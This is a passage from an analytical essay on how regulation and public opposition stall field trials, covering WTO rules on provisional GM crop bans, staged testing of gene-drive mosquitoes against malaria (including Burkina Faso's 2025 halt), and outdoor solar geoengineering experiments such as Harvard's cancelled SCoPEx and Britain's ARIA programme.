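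Some opponents would reject the crops whatever the trials found. *More than weeds* (Prasanna, Kishnan and Ravikanth, 2026) argues that herbicide-tolerant mustard does not suit small Indian farms, where people grow several crops together, and would make farmers depend on costly chemicals. A field trial could test parts of this argument, but the argument is largely about what kind of farming India should have, which voters and ministers have to decide.

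### A trade rule against permanent provisional bans

The duty to continue research that the European Commission cites comes from Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The article lets a government restrict a product provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient, but the government must review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time".

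The rule has had some force. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan, which required separate quarantine tests for each variety of certain imported fruits. Japan had not looked for evidence on whether the varieties differed, although that evidence would have been fairly easy to collect. The judges declined to set a general deadline, because a reasonable period depends on how hard the information is to get.

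The main WTO case on GM crops was *EC–Biotech*, a complaint that the United States, Canada and Argentina brought in 2003 over the halt in EU approvals since 1998. Several member states had said they would block approvals until the EU adopted new rules on labelling and tracing. Six member states had also banned particular crops that the EU had approved. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the EU over both the halt and the national bans, for different reasons.

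The panel found that the general moratorium had caused "undue delay" in the approval process. It required the EU only to reach decisions, and did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could refuse them.

The EU defended the national bans under Article 5.7. The panel read the article's requirement of insufficient evidence narrowly, to mean too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these crops and found no reason to ban them, so Article 5.7 did not apply. The bans therefore needed a supporting risk assessment, and the member states had none. Under this approach, a government can still rely on a minority scientific view, but it has to produce an assessment based on that view, because remaining doubts alone are not enough.

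Because the bans failed at this first step, the panel never had to decide whether the six governments had looked for more evidence or reviewed their bans in time. The best-known case about GM crops therefore did not test the part of Article 5.7 that matters most for deadlocks.

The article is also weak in practice. Only a government can bring a complaint, and it usually does so for its exporters. A Philippine university has no standing at the WTO when the country's courts stop its trials. The case against the EU took three years to reach a ruling, and the ultimate penalty is trade retaliation, which produces no data.

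After the ruling the EU went on approving GM crops for import, but very few for growing. In 2015 it changed the law so that member states could ban cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, without disputing the EU's assessment of environmental risk. Seventeen of the 28 member states did so that year for all or most of their territory. Because these bans do not depend on missing evidence, a successful field trial would give the states no legal reason to lift them.

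## Gene-drive mosquitoes and the field trials that have not happened

A gene that escapes from a GM crop spreads slowly, because a plant with one copy passes it to only about half of its offspring. A gene drive can raise that share to nearly 100%. Developers hope to use drives against malaria by spreading a gene that either stops mosquitoes from transmitting the parasite or makes mosquito populations collapse. Africa has about 95% of the world's malaria, but nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito there, as Okumu notes in Think Global Health.

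### How a drive spreads

Mosquitoes carry their chromosomes in pairs and pass on one of each pair at random. Most current drives change these odds with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. The drive is a stretch of DNA that codes for a cutting enzyme and a guide that directs the enzyme to one place in the genome. Researchers insert the drive at that same place.

When a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent, the enzyme in the cells that make its eggs or sperm cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the break using the drive-carrying chromosome as a template, which copies the drive into the gap. Those cells then have the drive on both chromosomes, so almost all of the mosquito's offspring inherit it.

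Let q be the share of chromosomes in the population that carry the drive, and c the conversion rate, meaning the share of ordinary chromosomes that the drive converts in mosquitoes that inherited one copy. If mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is

q' = q[1 + c(1 − q)]

At c = 0, which is ordinary inheritance, q never changes. At c = 0.9, a mosquito that inherited one copy passes the drive to 95% of its offspring. At that rate, a drive that starts on 1% of chromosomes reaches 22% after five generations and 95% after nine, and a mosquito generation lasts only a few weeks.

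Releasing fewer mosquitoes delays the spread but does not limit it. If the drive starts on 1 chromosome in 10,000, it is on more than 90% of them after 16 generations. The same calculation applies to a neighbouring population that receives a few stray carriers.

The drive can also spread even if it harms its carriers. When it is rare, its share grows by a factor of about (1 + c)(1 − s) per generation, where s is the fraction of surviving offspring that a carrier loses because of the drive. At c = 0.9, the drive spreads unless carriers lose more than 47% of their offspring. A drive might therefore be able to suppress a whole population, which natural selection would normally prevent.

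### Why a small release may not stay small

The formula leaves out several things that could slow a drive. If only a few mosquitoes escape, they may die before they mate. Cells also sometimes repair the cut without copying the drive, which can leave an altered sequence that the guide no longer matches. Mosquitoes with this sequence resist the drive, and natural selection favours them if the drive harms its carriers.

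In 2018 Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues published a study that used models to test whether resistance would keep a gene drive from invading wild populations. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had helped to propose CRISPR gene drives four years earlier. The study covered drives that alter a population without suppressing it. In the models, resistance kept these drives from completely taking over large populations, but even the least effective drives reported by then were likely to be highly invasive. A small release would often spread through the local population and then into others, even with very little migration between them.

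Noble, Esvelt and colleagues warned that self-sustaining gene drives could spread beyond the trial site in field trials of the kind the US National Academies had tentatively endorsed. They still thought such drives best suited to purposes such as malaria prevention, where the aim is to reach every wild population of the species.

Their warning applies most strongly to a trial on the African mainland, where few barriers separate mosquito populations. A government that permits a small release of a self-sustaining drive there should be prepared for it to become a full release.

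### The path from laboratory to field

The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) recommends staged testing, adapted from the World Health Organization's 2014 guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes. The stages are planning, laboratory work, confined field research, a series of open releases and long-term monitoring. Researchers may have to repeat a stage when new findings raise doubts, and they may need approval from regulators and local communities before moving to the next.

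In the planning phase, researchers, regulators and others agree on what the mosquito has to achieve. The Academies' hypothetical example for a gene-drive organism requires, among other things, that:

- more than 95% of the target species take up the drive;
- the target population fall by more than 60%, within a year of release;
- fewer than 1% of matings produce hybrids with related species over ten generations.

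Thresholds like these are almost a decision rule, but they cover whether the drive works much more fully than how much ecological harm would be too much.

Target Malaria, a research consortium with African, European and North American members, planned to gain experience by first releasing modified mosquitoes that have no drive and cannot spread in the same way. The table adds this step to the Academies' phases.

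| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and small cages | Whether the drive copies itself, whether it blocks the parasite, and how it affects survival and fertility | Behaviour among wild mosquitoes, in real weather |
| Large cages and outdoor screen-houses | Mating and population decline in more natural conditions | Long-distance movement and the genetic variety of wild populations |
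| Release of a non-driving strain | How far the insects fly, how long they live and whether they find mates | How a drive spreads over many generations |
| Release of a drive at an isolated site | Speed of spread, resistance in the wild and effects on other species nearby | Effects in places with different mosquitoes, climates or patterns of malaria |
| Wider open releases | Effects on malaria across whole districts | Rare or slow harms, which may appear when it is too late to stop the spread |

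In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive had eliminated caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations, and populations in later experiments in large indoor cages also collapsed. But a cage holds too few mosquitoes to rule out rare events, such as a form of resistance that arises in one in a million of the drive's cuts to DNA. A large wild population could produce that resistance quite quickly.

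The Academies' committee suggested traps, hand-held suction devices and insecticide for ending a field trial early, and advised researchers to check beforehand that the test insects are not resistant to the insecticide. These methods could stop a release that is still confined to one site. For a drive that had already escaped, the committee discussed a "reversal drive", a second drive that would undo the first, but in 2016 it called this theoretical. It wanted researchers to study such tools in the laboratory before starting outdoor trials.

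### Drives that run out, and islands

One way to confine a trial is to split the drive by putting the gene for the cutting enzyme on a different chromosome from the part meant to spread. The enzyme gene is inherited in the ordinary way, so it does not become more common. The other part can copy itself only in mosquitoes that also have the enzyme, and a smaller share of its carriers have it in each generation.

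The table below compares an ordinary gene, a split drive and a self-sustaining drive under the same assumptions as before, with c = 0.9 and no harm to carriers. The released mosquitoes have two copies of every part.

| Generations | Ordinary gene | Split drive | Self-sustaining drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 7 | 1% | 6% | 58% |
| 9 | 1% | 8% | 95% |

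Even the split drive continues to spread slowly in this calculation, because nothing removes the enzyme gene. If that gene reduces the mosquito's fitness, natural selection gradually eliminates it and the spread ends.

A self-exhausting drive, also called a daisy-chain drive, extends this idea. In a chain of three parts, the first helps the second to spread, and the second helps the third, which carries the useful trait. Nothing helps the first part, so it dies out, and the others then lose their advantage in turn. Adding parts makes the drive spread further, so designers can choose roughly how far it spreads in a trial. Before relying on either design outdoors, designers would have to show that the parts are very unlikely to recombine into a self-sustaining drive.

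Researchers can test a split drive as a substitute for a self-sustaining one. They can measure how efficiently the cutting and copying work in wild mosquitoes, how often resistance appears, and whether the new trait survives outside a cage. If the split drive failed or caused harm, they would learn this without having released a self-sustaining drive. However, they cannot use it to learn what happens when a drive reaches nearly every mosquito in a region, because they would have to keep releasing large numbers of insects to approach that level.

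Islands offer a physical barrier instead. The Academies' committee considers them ideal for early field research and gives an uninhabited island as an example of natural containment. But a trial on an island without people could not test whether a drive reduces human disease, and the main African malaria mosquitoes depend heavily on human blood. A useful malaria trial would need an inhabited island, where boats or aircraft might carry mosquitoes away. Using a split drive on a remote island would provide two barriers, so the failure of one would not be enough to start an uncontrolled spread.

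### What the UN and the IUCN decided

Developers were relieved when the 2016 UN biodiversity meeting declined to adopt a moratorium on gene drives. Andrea Crisanti, a parasitologist at Imperial College London, and others had worried that a moratorium would scare away funders and prevent field tests, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. But the delegates noted that their existing advice on precaution could apply to some gene-drive organisms.

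The 2018 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity went further. It calls on governments to consider introducing gene-drive organisms into the environment, "including for experimental releases", only under these conditions:

- Scientists have carried out sound risk assessments, case by case.
- Measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, as appropriate.
- Where appropriate, someone has sought or obtained the consent, or the "approval and involvement", of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

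The first two conditions do not require proof of safety. A government could assess a small trial using laboratory data, models and the results of non-driving releases, so the decision does not create a deadlock. The third condition is harder to interpret, because national laws and circumstances determine how it applies, and "sought or obtained" could mean that asking is enough.

Opponents and developers of gene drives both found something to welcome. Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, which campaigns against gene drives, said in Down To Earth that the decision gave local communities the power "to step on the brakes". The peasant movement La Via Campesina, however, told Intellectual Property Watch (2018) that the UN should have agreed a clear moratorium. Developers could point out that governments were still free to approve trials.

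The next major dispute came in 2024, when governments received voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition of supporters, praised the guidance in its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) for considering benefits to human health as well as risks.

In October 2025 members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments and conservation groups, rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology that favours case-by-case decisions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition of supporters, acknowledged in its *Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025* (2025) that the policy was "not a blanket endorsement".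 IUCN votes do not bind national regulators, but a moratorium would have given opponents a strong argument to put to them.

The UN biodiversity conference took up the subject again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 and adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The main dispute beforehand was over wording. The draft in the Convention's *Synthetic biology* (2026) left open whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to take a precautionary approach, and whether to add that the approach should be science-based. It referred to the Rio Declaration's weak version of precaution, and none of its options included a ban on field trials.

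### Burkina Faso withdraws its permission

The most damaging setback came from a national government and involved mosquitoes without a gene drive. Target Malaria's partners at the Research Institute in Health Sciences in Burkina Faso wanted to release males modified to father almost only sons. Male mosquitoes do not bite. The modification is inherited in the ordinary way, so it should not spread through a population as a gene drive can.

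The preparations followed the staged approach closely. The consortium had worked in the country since 2012 and had released sterile modified males in another village in 2019. According to Target Malaria (2025), the national biosafety agency authorised the new release on 11 July 2025, and the environmental assessment agency gave a favourable opinion four days later. An ethics committee also approved the release, and the communities at the field sites agreed to it.

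On 11 August the scientists released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. One week later the police raided their institute, sealed its offices and laboratories, and searched the staff's pockets for mosquitoes, according to minutes of a later meeting cited in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended all the project's activities in the country. The scientists killed the mosquitoes in their insectary, and the government sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

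The spraying also kept researchers from learning most of what they could have learned from the release. Researchers had to keep catching the males to measure how long they lived and how far they travelled.

More safety data would probably not have saved the trial, since the responsible agencies had already accepted the evidence and officials above them ordered the halt. Okumu concludes that sovereignty, transparency and public legitimacy are essential for this research. That is fair, but it doesn't help other developers plan much, because this project had local consent and every permit it needed. If a government can cancel a lawful trial after a week, staged testing depends on political support that lasts longer than the trial.

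### Where the work continues

Tanzania has concentrated on contained research. Scientists at the Ifakara Health Institute, working with Imperial College London, developed the first gene-drive-capable mosquitoes made in Africa. The mosquitoes carry a trait that hinders the malaria parasite. In contained tests, the trait worked against parasites circulating naturally in the area, which tests on laboratory-grown parasites could not have shown. The malaria-blocking gene can drive only with a separate source of the cutting enzyme, as in a split drive.

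Dickson Lwetoijera, the institute's principal scientist on the project, described its aims at a national research conference in Arusha in June 2026, and participants there called the technology promising for eliminating malaria in Tanzania (allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026)). Developing the mosquitoes locally gives Tanzanian regulators and scientists experience with them before anyone has to decide about a release.

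In Uganda, Target Malaria is still working with regulators, communities and non-driving strains, but it has no releases planned. Opposition to gene drives has not prevented every African trial of modified mosquitoes, however. In 2024, Djibouti's government and the British company Oxitec began releasing modified males whose daughters die before adulthood, to control an invasive malaria mosquito that thrives in cities. These males carry no gene drive, and the modification gradually disappears once releases stop.

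Equatorial Guinea may be the most important place to watch. It has partnered with the University of California Malaria Initiative, which includes Lanzaro and Kormos, and is considering gene drives as part of its malaria strategy. Its territory includes Annobón, a small inhabited island about 350 kilometres from the African mainland. Mosquitoes would be very unlikely to migrate that far naturally, but they could still travel on ships or planes.

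### Do regulators confuse trials with deployment?

Lanzaro and Kormos complain that the groups discussing global rules for gene drives confuse trials with deployment. They would leave confined trials to the host country's authorities, and they want the trials to begin soon because, they argue, nothing else can measure the risk accurately.

The UN texts partly support this complaint. The 2018 decision applies the same conditions to experimental releases as to any other introduction, and the 2026 draft's call for precaution covered "research and development, innovation, environmental releases and use" in a single phrase. But the UN wording does not prevent regulators from treating a split drive on an island very differently from a self-sustaining drive on the mainland, because case-by-case assessment lets them do so.

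It is reasonable to treat a mainland trial of a self-sustaining drive like a deployment, because the trial could become one. Lanzaro and Kormos's argument depends on the trial being confined, so a developer who uses it should have to show what confines the trial. The argument is much more convincing for split drives, remote islands and strains with no drive. Refusing a trial in those cases because of what a continental release might do would be a mistake.

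The complaint also does not explain what happened in Burkina Faso. Regulators there judged a small trial according to its scale and approved it, but the government then stopped the whole project.

Critics who stress consent have a different objection, which a better risk assessment would not remove. If a drive could reach other villages or countries, the people at the release site cannot agree to it on everyone else's behalf. How many people should be asked depends on how far the drive can spread. A split drive that stays near one village needs the agreement of that village and perhaps its neighbours, but nobody has a workable procedure for asking everyone a self-sustaining drive might reach.

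The proposal to leave regulation to the host country has a similar problem at borders. Among the questions that Okumu says Africa cannot take lightly is what would happen if modified mosquitoes crossed into a country that never consented. The Cartagena Protocol, a UN treaty on modified organisms, requires governments to notify and consult neighbours when such a crossing is likely to cause significant harm, but it gives the neighbours no veto. National regulation is enough if the mosquitoes in a trial will almost certainly stay within the country, but if they might spread beyond it, the neighbouring governments should have a say before the release.

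*Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026), a briefing from Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the technology, calls for stronger regulation in developing countries first, along with rules on liability and redress for damage. Meeting these demands would take time and money, but governments could do so without releasing any mosquitoes. This reason for delay can therefore end, unless critics keep raising the standard.

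Like Lanzaro and Kormos, Okumu wants field evidence, but he would not let developers produce it alone. Under his proposal, they would supply the mosquitoes, the safety data and a statement of what their product should achieve. Independent consortia led by African institutions would then run the trials under national authorities, with public rules for financing, monitoring and stopping them. Developers would not control the trials or the evidence. This resembles Britain's arrangement for its farm-scale trials, and it would answer the suspicion that developers are judging their own product. However, trials would take longer to organise, and the independent teams would still depend on the developers' knowledge of the insects.

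### No ban, and no application to refuse

No international rule prohibits a gene-drive field trial. Lanzaro and Kormos are right that permission has stalled, but some permits are missing for reasons other than refusal. In Uganda the developers have no release planned, and in Tanzania the work is still under containment. In Burkina Faso the developers were still testing a strain without a drive when the government expelled the project.

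A strict deadlock would exist if a regulator demanded field results from a self-sustaining drive before allowing anyone to release one. No government is known to have set that requirement. But regulators usually don't tell applicants what evidence would be enough, so applicants cannot know whether another year of cage experiments would bring a trial closer.

Equatorial Guinea could avoid this by publishing its requirements before it receives an application. It could ask for a split drive first, name an independent team to run the trial, and specify which results would end the project or allow a larger release. For an island trial, it could also agree with nearby countries such as Gabon and São Tomé and Príncipe on how to monitor ports and airports for escaped mosquitoes. If it then refused, the developers would at least know which requirement they had not met.

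## Outdoor experiments on reflecting sunlight

A kilogram of dust released high in the atmosphere to test ways of reflecting sunlight soon thins out to almost nothing, but critics doubt that such a small test can reveal much about releasing millions of tonnes. Gene-drive developers, by contrast, have to persuade regulators that a small release will stay small.

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a little more sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. In the most studied version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spread fine particles about 20 kilometres up, copying the effect of large volcanic eruptions. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) reports that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered global temperatures by roughly 0.5°C for about two years. Another version, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds to make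 them more reflective. Neither method removes carbon dioxide from the air or stops the oceans from becoming more acidic. If people relied on particles for decades and then suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise quickly, an effect researchers call termination shock.

### What a few kilograms can reveal

A small outdoor test can measure processes that computer models have to approximate. The best-studied particles are sulphates, which occur naturally in the stratosphere but destroy ozone and warm the air around them. Calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone, might do less of both. The Keutsch Group, a Harvard laboratory that planned to release some, says nobody knows how it would react in the stratosphere because it does not occur there naturally. The group adds that laboratory work has not covered all the relevant reactions.

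Another open question is how large the particles grow. Particles that clump together reflect less sunlight per kilogram and fall out of the stratosphere sooner. Wake Smith (2025) notes that models differ substantially on particle growth and suggests settling the question by releasing a planeload of material from a converted business jet. A test on marine clouds can show whether a given spray brightens them.

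A test as small as the one the Harvard team planned cannot show how cooling the planet would change rainfall in a particular region, or what decades of use would do. The team planned to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material. The Pinatubo eruption put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, more than seven billion times as much.

The small quantity also makes the test physically safe. The Harvard team estimated that, if it had used sulphate, it would have released less than a typical airliner produces in one minute of flight from the sulphur in its fuel. This addresses the fear that the test itself would cause harm, but many opponents were more worried about where the research would lead.

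### Which rules leave room for experiments

In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention decided that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have considered the risks. They exempted small scientific studies in a "controlled setting" if researchers need specific data and have assessed the environmental effects beforehand.

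The exemption prevents a deadlock, although people can disagree about whether the open air is a controlled setting. The Harvard team argued that the decision did not apply to its test because the test would not affect biodiversity. The decision is also not binding. *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, by SRM360, a non-profit that provides information on the subject, describes it as an invitation to consider a moratorium, which no country had taken up by 2025.

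In 2022, a group of academics proposed a much stricter measure, the International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. Countries that joined would promise not to use the technology, fund research on it with public money, grant patents on it or allow outdoor experiments. The proposal states no conditions for lifting these restrictions. Its supporters say the agreement's duration would remain open to political debate, but SRM360 considers it a ban in practice. The agreement is not a deadlock in the strict sense, because no evidence would end it, but it would still stop public researchers from producing evidence that might change people's minds.

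In the United States, Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* counts 70 bills in 29 states in the latest legislative session, nearly all of which failed. Some supporters of the bills believe that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals, and others object to anyone altering the weather without consent.

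Florida's law forbids releasing substances into the air "for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, weather, climate, or intensity of sunlight". Offenders can face a felony charge and a fine of up to $100,000. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* classes this as a ban on implementation, not on research. The quoted wording might give a defence to a scientist who released dust only to watch how it clumped, but probably not to one who sprayed a cloud to see whether it brightened.

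| Rule or proposal | Status | Small outdoor experiments | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN biodiversity decision, 2010 | Adopted, not binding | Exempt, under conditions | An adequate scientific basis and consideration of the risks |
| Non-use agreement, 2022 | Proposal | Forbidden | Nothing stated |
| Climate Overshoot Commission (a non-governmental group), 2023 | Proposal | Exempt | Strong science and adequate governance |
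| European Commission's chief scientific advisers, 2024 | Proposal for an EU moratorium | Exempt | A scientific and political consensus |
| Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana laws, 2024–2025 | In force | Largely forbidden | Repeal |

The state bans have stopped very little so far. Hester and Segall report that Florida has recorded no violations, and that its environment department had gone 68 years without receiving an application to modify the weather.

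Few outdoor experiments have taken place. The Federation of American Scientists cites an SRM360 list of 14 for the years 2008 to 2028. Researchers had completed three, and the other 11 were either cancelled or still to come. The cancellations began well before the state bans. In 2011 British scientists planned to test equipment by using a balloon to pump water one kilometre into the sky, but they never launched it, according to a news item listed by Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026).

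### Harvard's balloon

The best-known cancelled experiment is Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, which researchers first proposed in 2014. A balloon would have carried instruments and propellers to an altitude of about 20 kilometres and released particles there. The propellers' wake would have mixed the particles into a column of air one kilometre long and 100 metres across. Even a 2-kilogram release would have produced a concentration of only about a quarter of a milligram per cubic metre. The balloon would then have flown back and forth through the column, ideally for more than 24 hours, to measure how the particles clumped, scattered light and changed the air's chemistry.

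The team wanted to get better numbers for the models, not to test whether particles reflect sunlight, which nobody seriously doubts. It said that the models' limitations might be making geoengineering "look too good", so the results could have weakened the case for using the technology.

The team planned a first flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to check the steering, power, navigation and communications of a new type of balloon platform. The flight would have carried no particles and no equipment for releasing them. More than 300 stratospheric balloons flew in 2019, so in physical terms the flight would have been routine.

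The team chose Sweden largely because the Swedish Space Corporation had a balloon launcher available that summer and American operators did not. The plan was already well advanced when the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, learned of it. In the *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups objected to the technology that the project might lead to, which they said carried "risks of catastrophic consequences".

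An independent advisory committee that Harvard had set up to oversee the project recommended suspending the flight until the Swedish public could discuss it. The Swedish Space Corporation called the flight off on 31 March 2021. David Keith, one of the project's leaders, said the test might move to the United States (Goering 2021, *Sweden rejects pioneering test of solar geoengineering tech*), but it never did. Harvard announced the end of SCoPEx in March 2024. Frank Keutsch, the principal investigator, told Scientific American that it was time to pursue other research (*High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*).

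The flight lacked social permission, as did some of the Philippine eggplant trials. No law had forbidden the flight, and more data on particles would not have saved it. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the advisory committee for part of its existence, says in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the planned public engagement never took place. The committee joined the project several years after it began, so it looked like an afterthought, and its members and the scientists struggled to agree on who should lead the engagement.

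Consulting people earlier might have won over some of those who felt excluded, but probably not opponents such as Lili Fuhr of Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation. She told Goering that the technology needed no further research because "We know enough about its dangers", a view that leaves no reason to accept even a harmless experiment.

In 2024 a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, as part of a cloud-brightening project. The city council voted unanimously to stop them. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the vote to the team's failure to tell the public and local leaders well in advance, rather than to opposition to the idea.

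### Britain pays for outdoor tests

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has tried to settle permission before experiments begin. Its £56.8 million programme supports 22 projects, five of which include outdoor tests. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) presents the programme director's argument that current policies would lead to at least 2.8°C of warming, and that the risks of research should be weighed against the risks of facing that warming without evidence.

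ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* lists the conditions for an outdoor test:

- Its effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and it may not release anything toxic.
- Independent experts must assess its legality and environmental impact, and ARIA must publish their findings before the test starts.
- The researchers must involve local people in designing it.
- An oversight committee must review the plan, including the quality of the local engagement.

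The committee can only make recommendations. ARIA's chief executive decides, but must publish the committee's advice and explain any departure from it. Critics can cite this record if the agency overrules its advisers, although the agency is still judging projects it chose to fund.

Britain has not held a public consultation on whether the programme should exist. In an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that ARIA did not intend to hold one. A different public funder paid for a national dialogue on the technology from autumn 2025 to spring 2026, according to NERC's *Solar radiation modification*. Local people can influence a test near their homes but had no formal say on the programme itself.

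By September 2026, only one of the five teams had carried out an outdoor test with ARIA's money.

| Test | Place | Progress by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping seawater onto sea ice to thicken it | Northern Canada | First season complete, starting with 0.1 square kilometres |
| Spraying seawater to brighten clouds | Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Preparing; the team ran earlier tests with other funding |
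| Giving fog an electric charge | Three possible British sites | Talking to residents; tests possible in winter 2027–28 |
| Spraying seawater to brighten clouds | Britain | No outdoor test before 2028 |
| Exposing milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere | Britain or elsewhere | Design and choice of site |

The Canadian test shows that the approval process can reach a decision. The oversight committee sent its recommendations on 9 December 2025, ARIA replied nine days later in *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), and work began in January. But no proposal as contentious as SCoPEx has yet gone through the process. The Canadian project continued earlier fieldwork and put only pumped seawater into the air.

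ARIA's rules may exclude releasing particles into the stratosphere. Fine particles can stay there for a year or more, so a team would have to argue that their effects would end long before the particles came down. In ARIA's own stratospheric test, a remotely piloted glider will carry mineral dust in a container that exposes it to the surrounding air, then bring it all back. The test should show how the minerals age at that height, but it will not show how loose particles clump together in a plume, which was one of the main things SCoPEx was meant to measure.

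### Private companies and hidden work

In 2022, while Harvard was looking for permission, the entrepreneur Luke Iseman released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Baja California, Mexico, without announcing his plans or asking anyone, according to MIT Technology Review. He later co-founded Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" for such launches. The company stopped working in Mexico after the government said it would prohibit geoengineering.

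Stardust, a US-Israeli company, raised $60 million in 2025, bringing its total to $75 million, and planned airborne experiments for April 2026, according to *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*. It hopes to sell its system to governments and see it in use by the end of the decade.

Some researchers fear that blocking open experiments will leave the field to companies like these. In *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, Temple quotes the economist Gernot Wagner, a former director of Harvard's geoengineering programme, as saying that the withdrawal of responsible researchers gives "ample room for irresponsible actors". Bedsworth quotes one of the SCoPEx leaders as saying that if they did it again, "we won't be open in the same way".

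That remark is direct evidence that opposition can make scientists more secretive. The evidence that bans drive work towards companies is weaker. Iseman's launches came before any of the three state bans, and Stardust's investors might have backed it even if SCoPEx had flown. State bans also apply to companies. More likely, public opposition deters universities, which have reputations to protect, much more than it deters someone prepared to launch a balloon unannounced.

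American regulators would have trouble noticing the difference. Anyone who modifies the weather must report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but the agency cannot refuse permission. Hester and Segall cite a February 2026 government audit that estimated that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error and found that the forms were not designed to record solar geoengineering.

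### Is full use the only real test?

The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’* criticises scientists who call for small field experiments without addressing what those experiments cannot reveal. The dangers that matter most, such as a weaker monsoon, would appear only if someone changed the climate. On this view, small tests make the technology seem increasingly normal and respectable without showing that it is safe.

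Simple statistics support the first part of the argument. Let σ be the usual year-to-year variation in a region's rainfall and Δ the change that geoengineering would cause. If scientists have a long earlier record for comparison, the number of years they need for an 80% chance of detecting the change, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n ≈ 7.8 × (σ/Δ)²

If rainfall varies by 10% from year to year and full-scale use would reduce the average by 5%, scientists would need about 31 years to detect the reduction. A more cautious trial at a tenth of full strength would reduce rainfall by only 0.5%, which would take about 3,100 years to detect. The effect on global average temperature would be much easier to detect, but people depend on local rain. A trial long and strong enough to measure the effect on local rain directly would already be deployment, and the risk of termination shock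 would make it hard to end.

Supporters of research reply that no single experiment has to answer the whole question. The Pinatubo eruption showed how the planet responds to a large, sudden dose of sulphate. People would add particles continuously, and the new material would stick to the old, making the particles larger. Process experiments can measure this growth, and researchers can then use the results in climate models to estimate the effects on temperature and rain. The models might omit a step, as with any hazard that researchers test one step at a time.

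Reflective, a non-profit that wants to speed up the research, accepts in *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* that some uncertainty would remain after all the modelling and small experiments, and that only observing an actual deployment could remove it. A government that demanded direct proof of safe rainfall before any deployment would therefore create a deadlock that no small experiment could break.

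Small tests are still worth running if they can rule out an option. If tests showed that calcium carbonate destroys ozone, or that particles clump so quickly that they reflect little light, scientists could drop that option without having altered the climate. A favorable result would show only that one known problem was smaller than feared.

The evidence on whether early experiments build momentum toward deployment is mixed. Opponents stopped SCoPEx and the Alameda project quite easily, so early plans do not inevitably lead to deployment. But Stardust plans to move from first experiments to full use within a few years, and the field is growing. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, though Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes them as deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

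There is also reason to doubt that governments would act on the scientific evidence. ARIA funded two studies of how negotiations over deployment might unfold. Its *Who decides?* (2026) reports that politics, strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to outweigh climate concerns, and that scientific experts were often overlooked.

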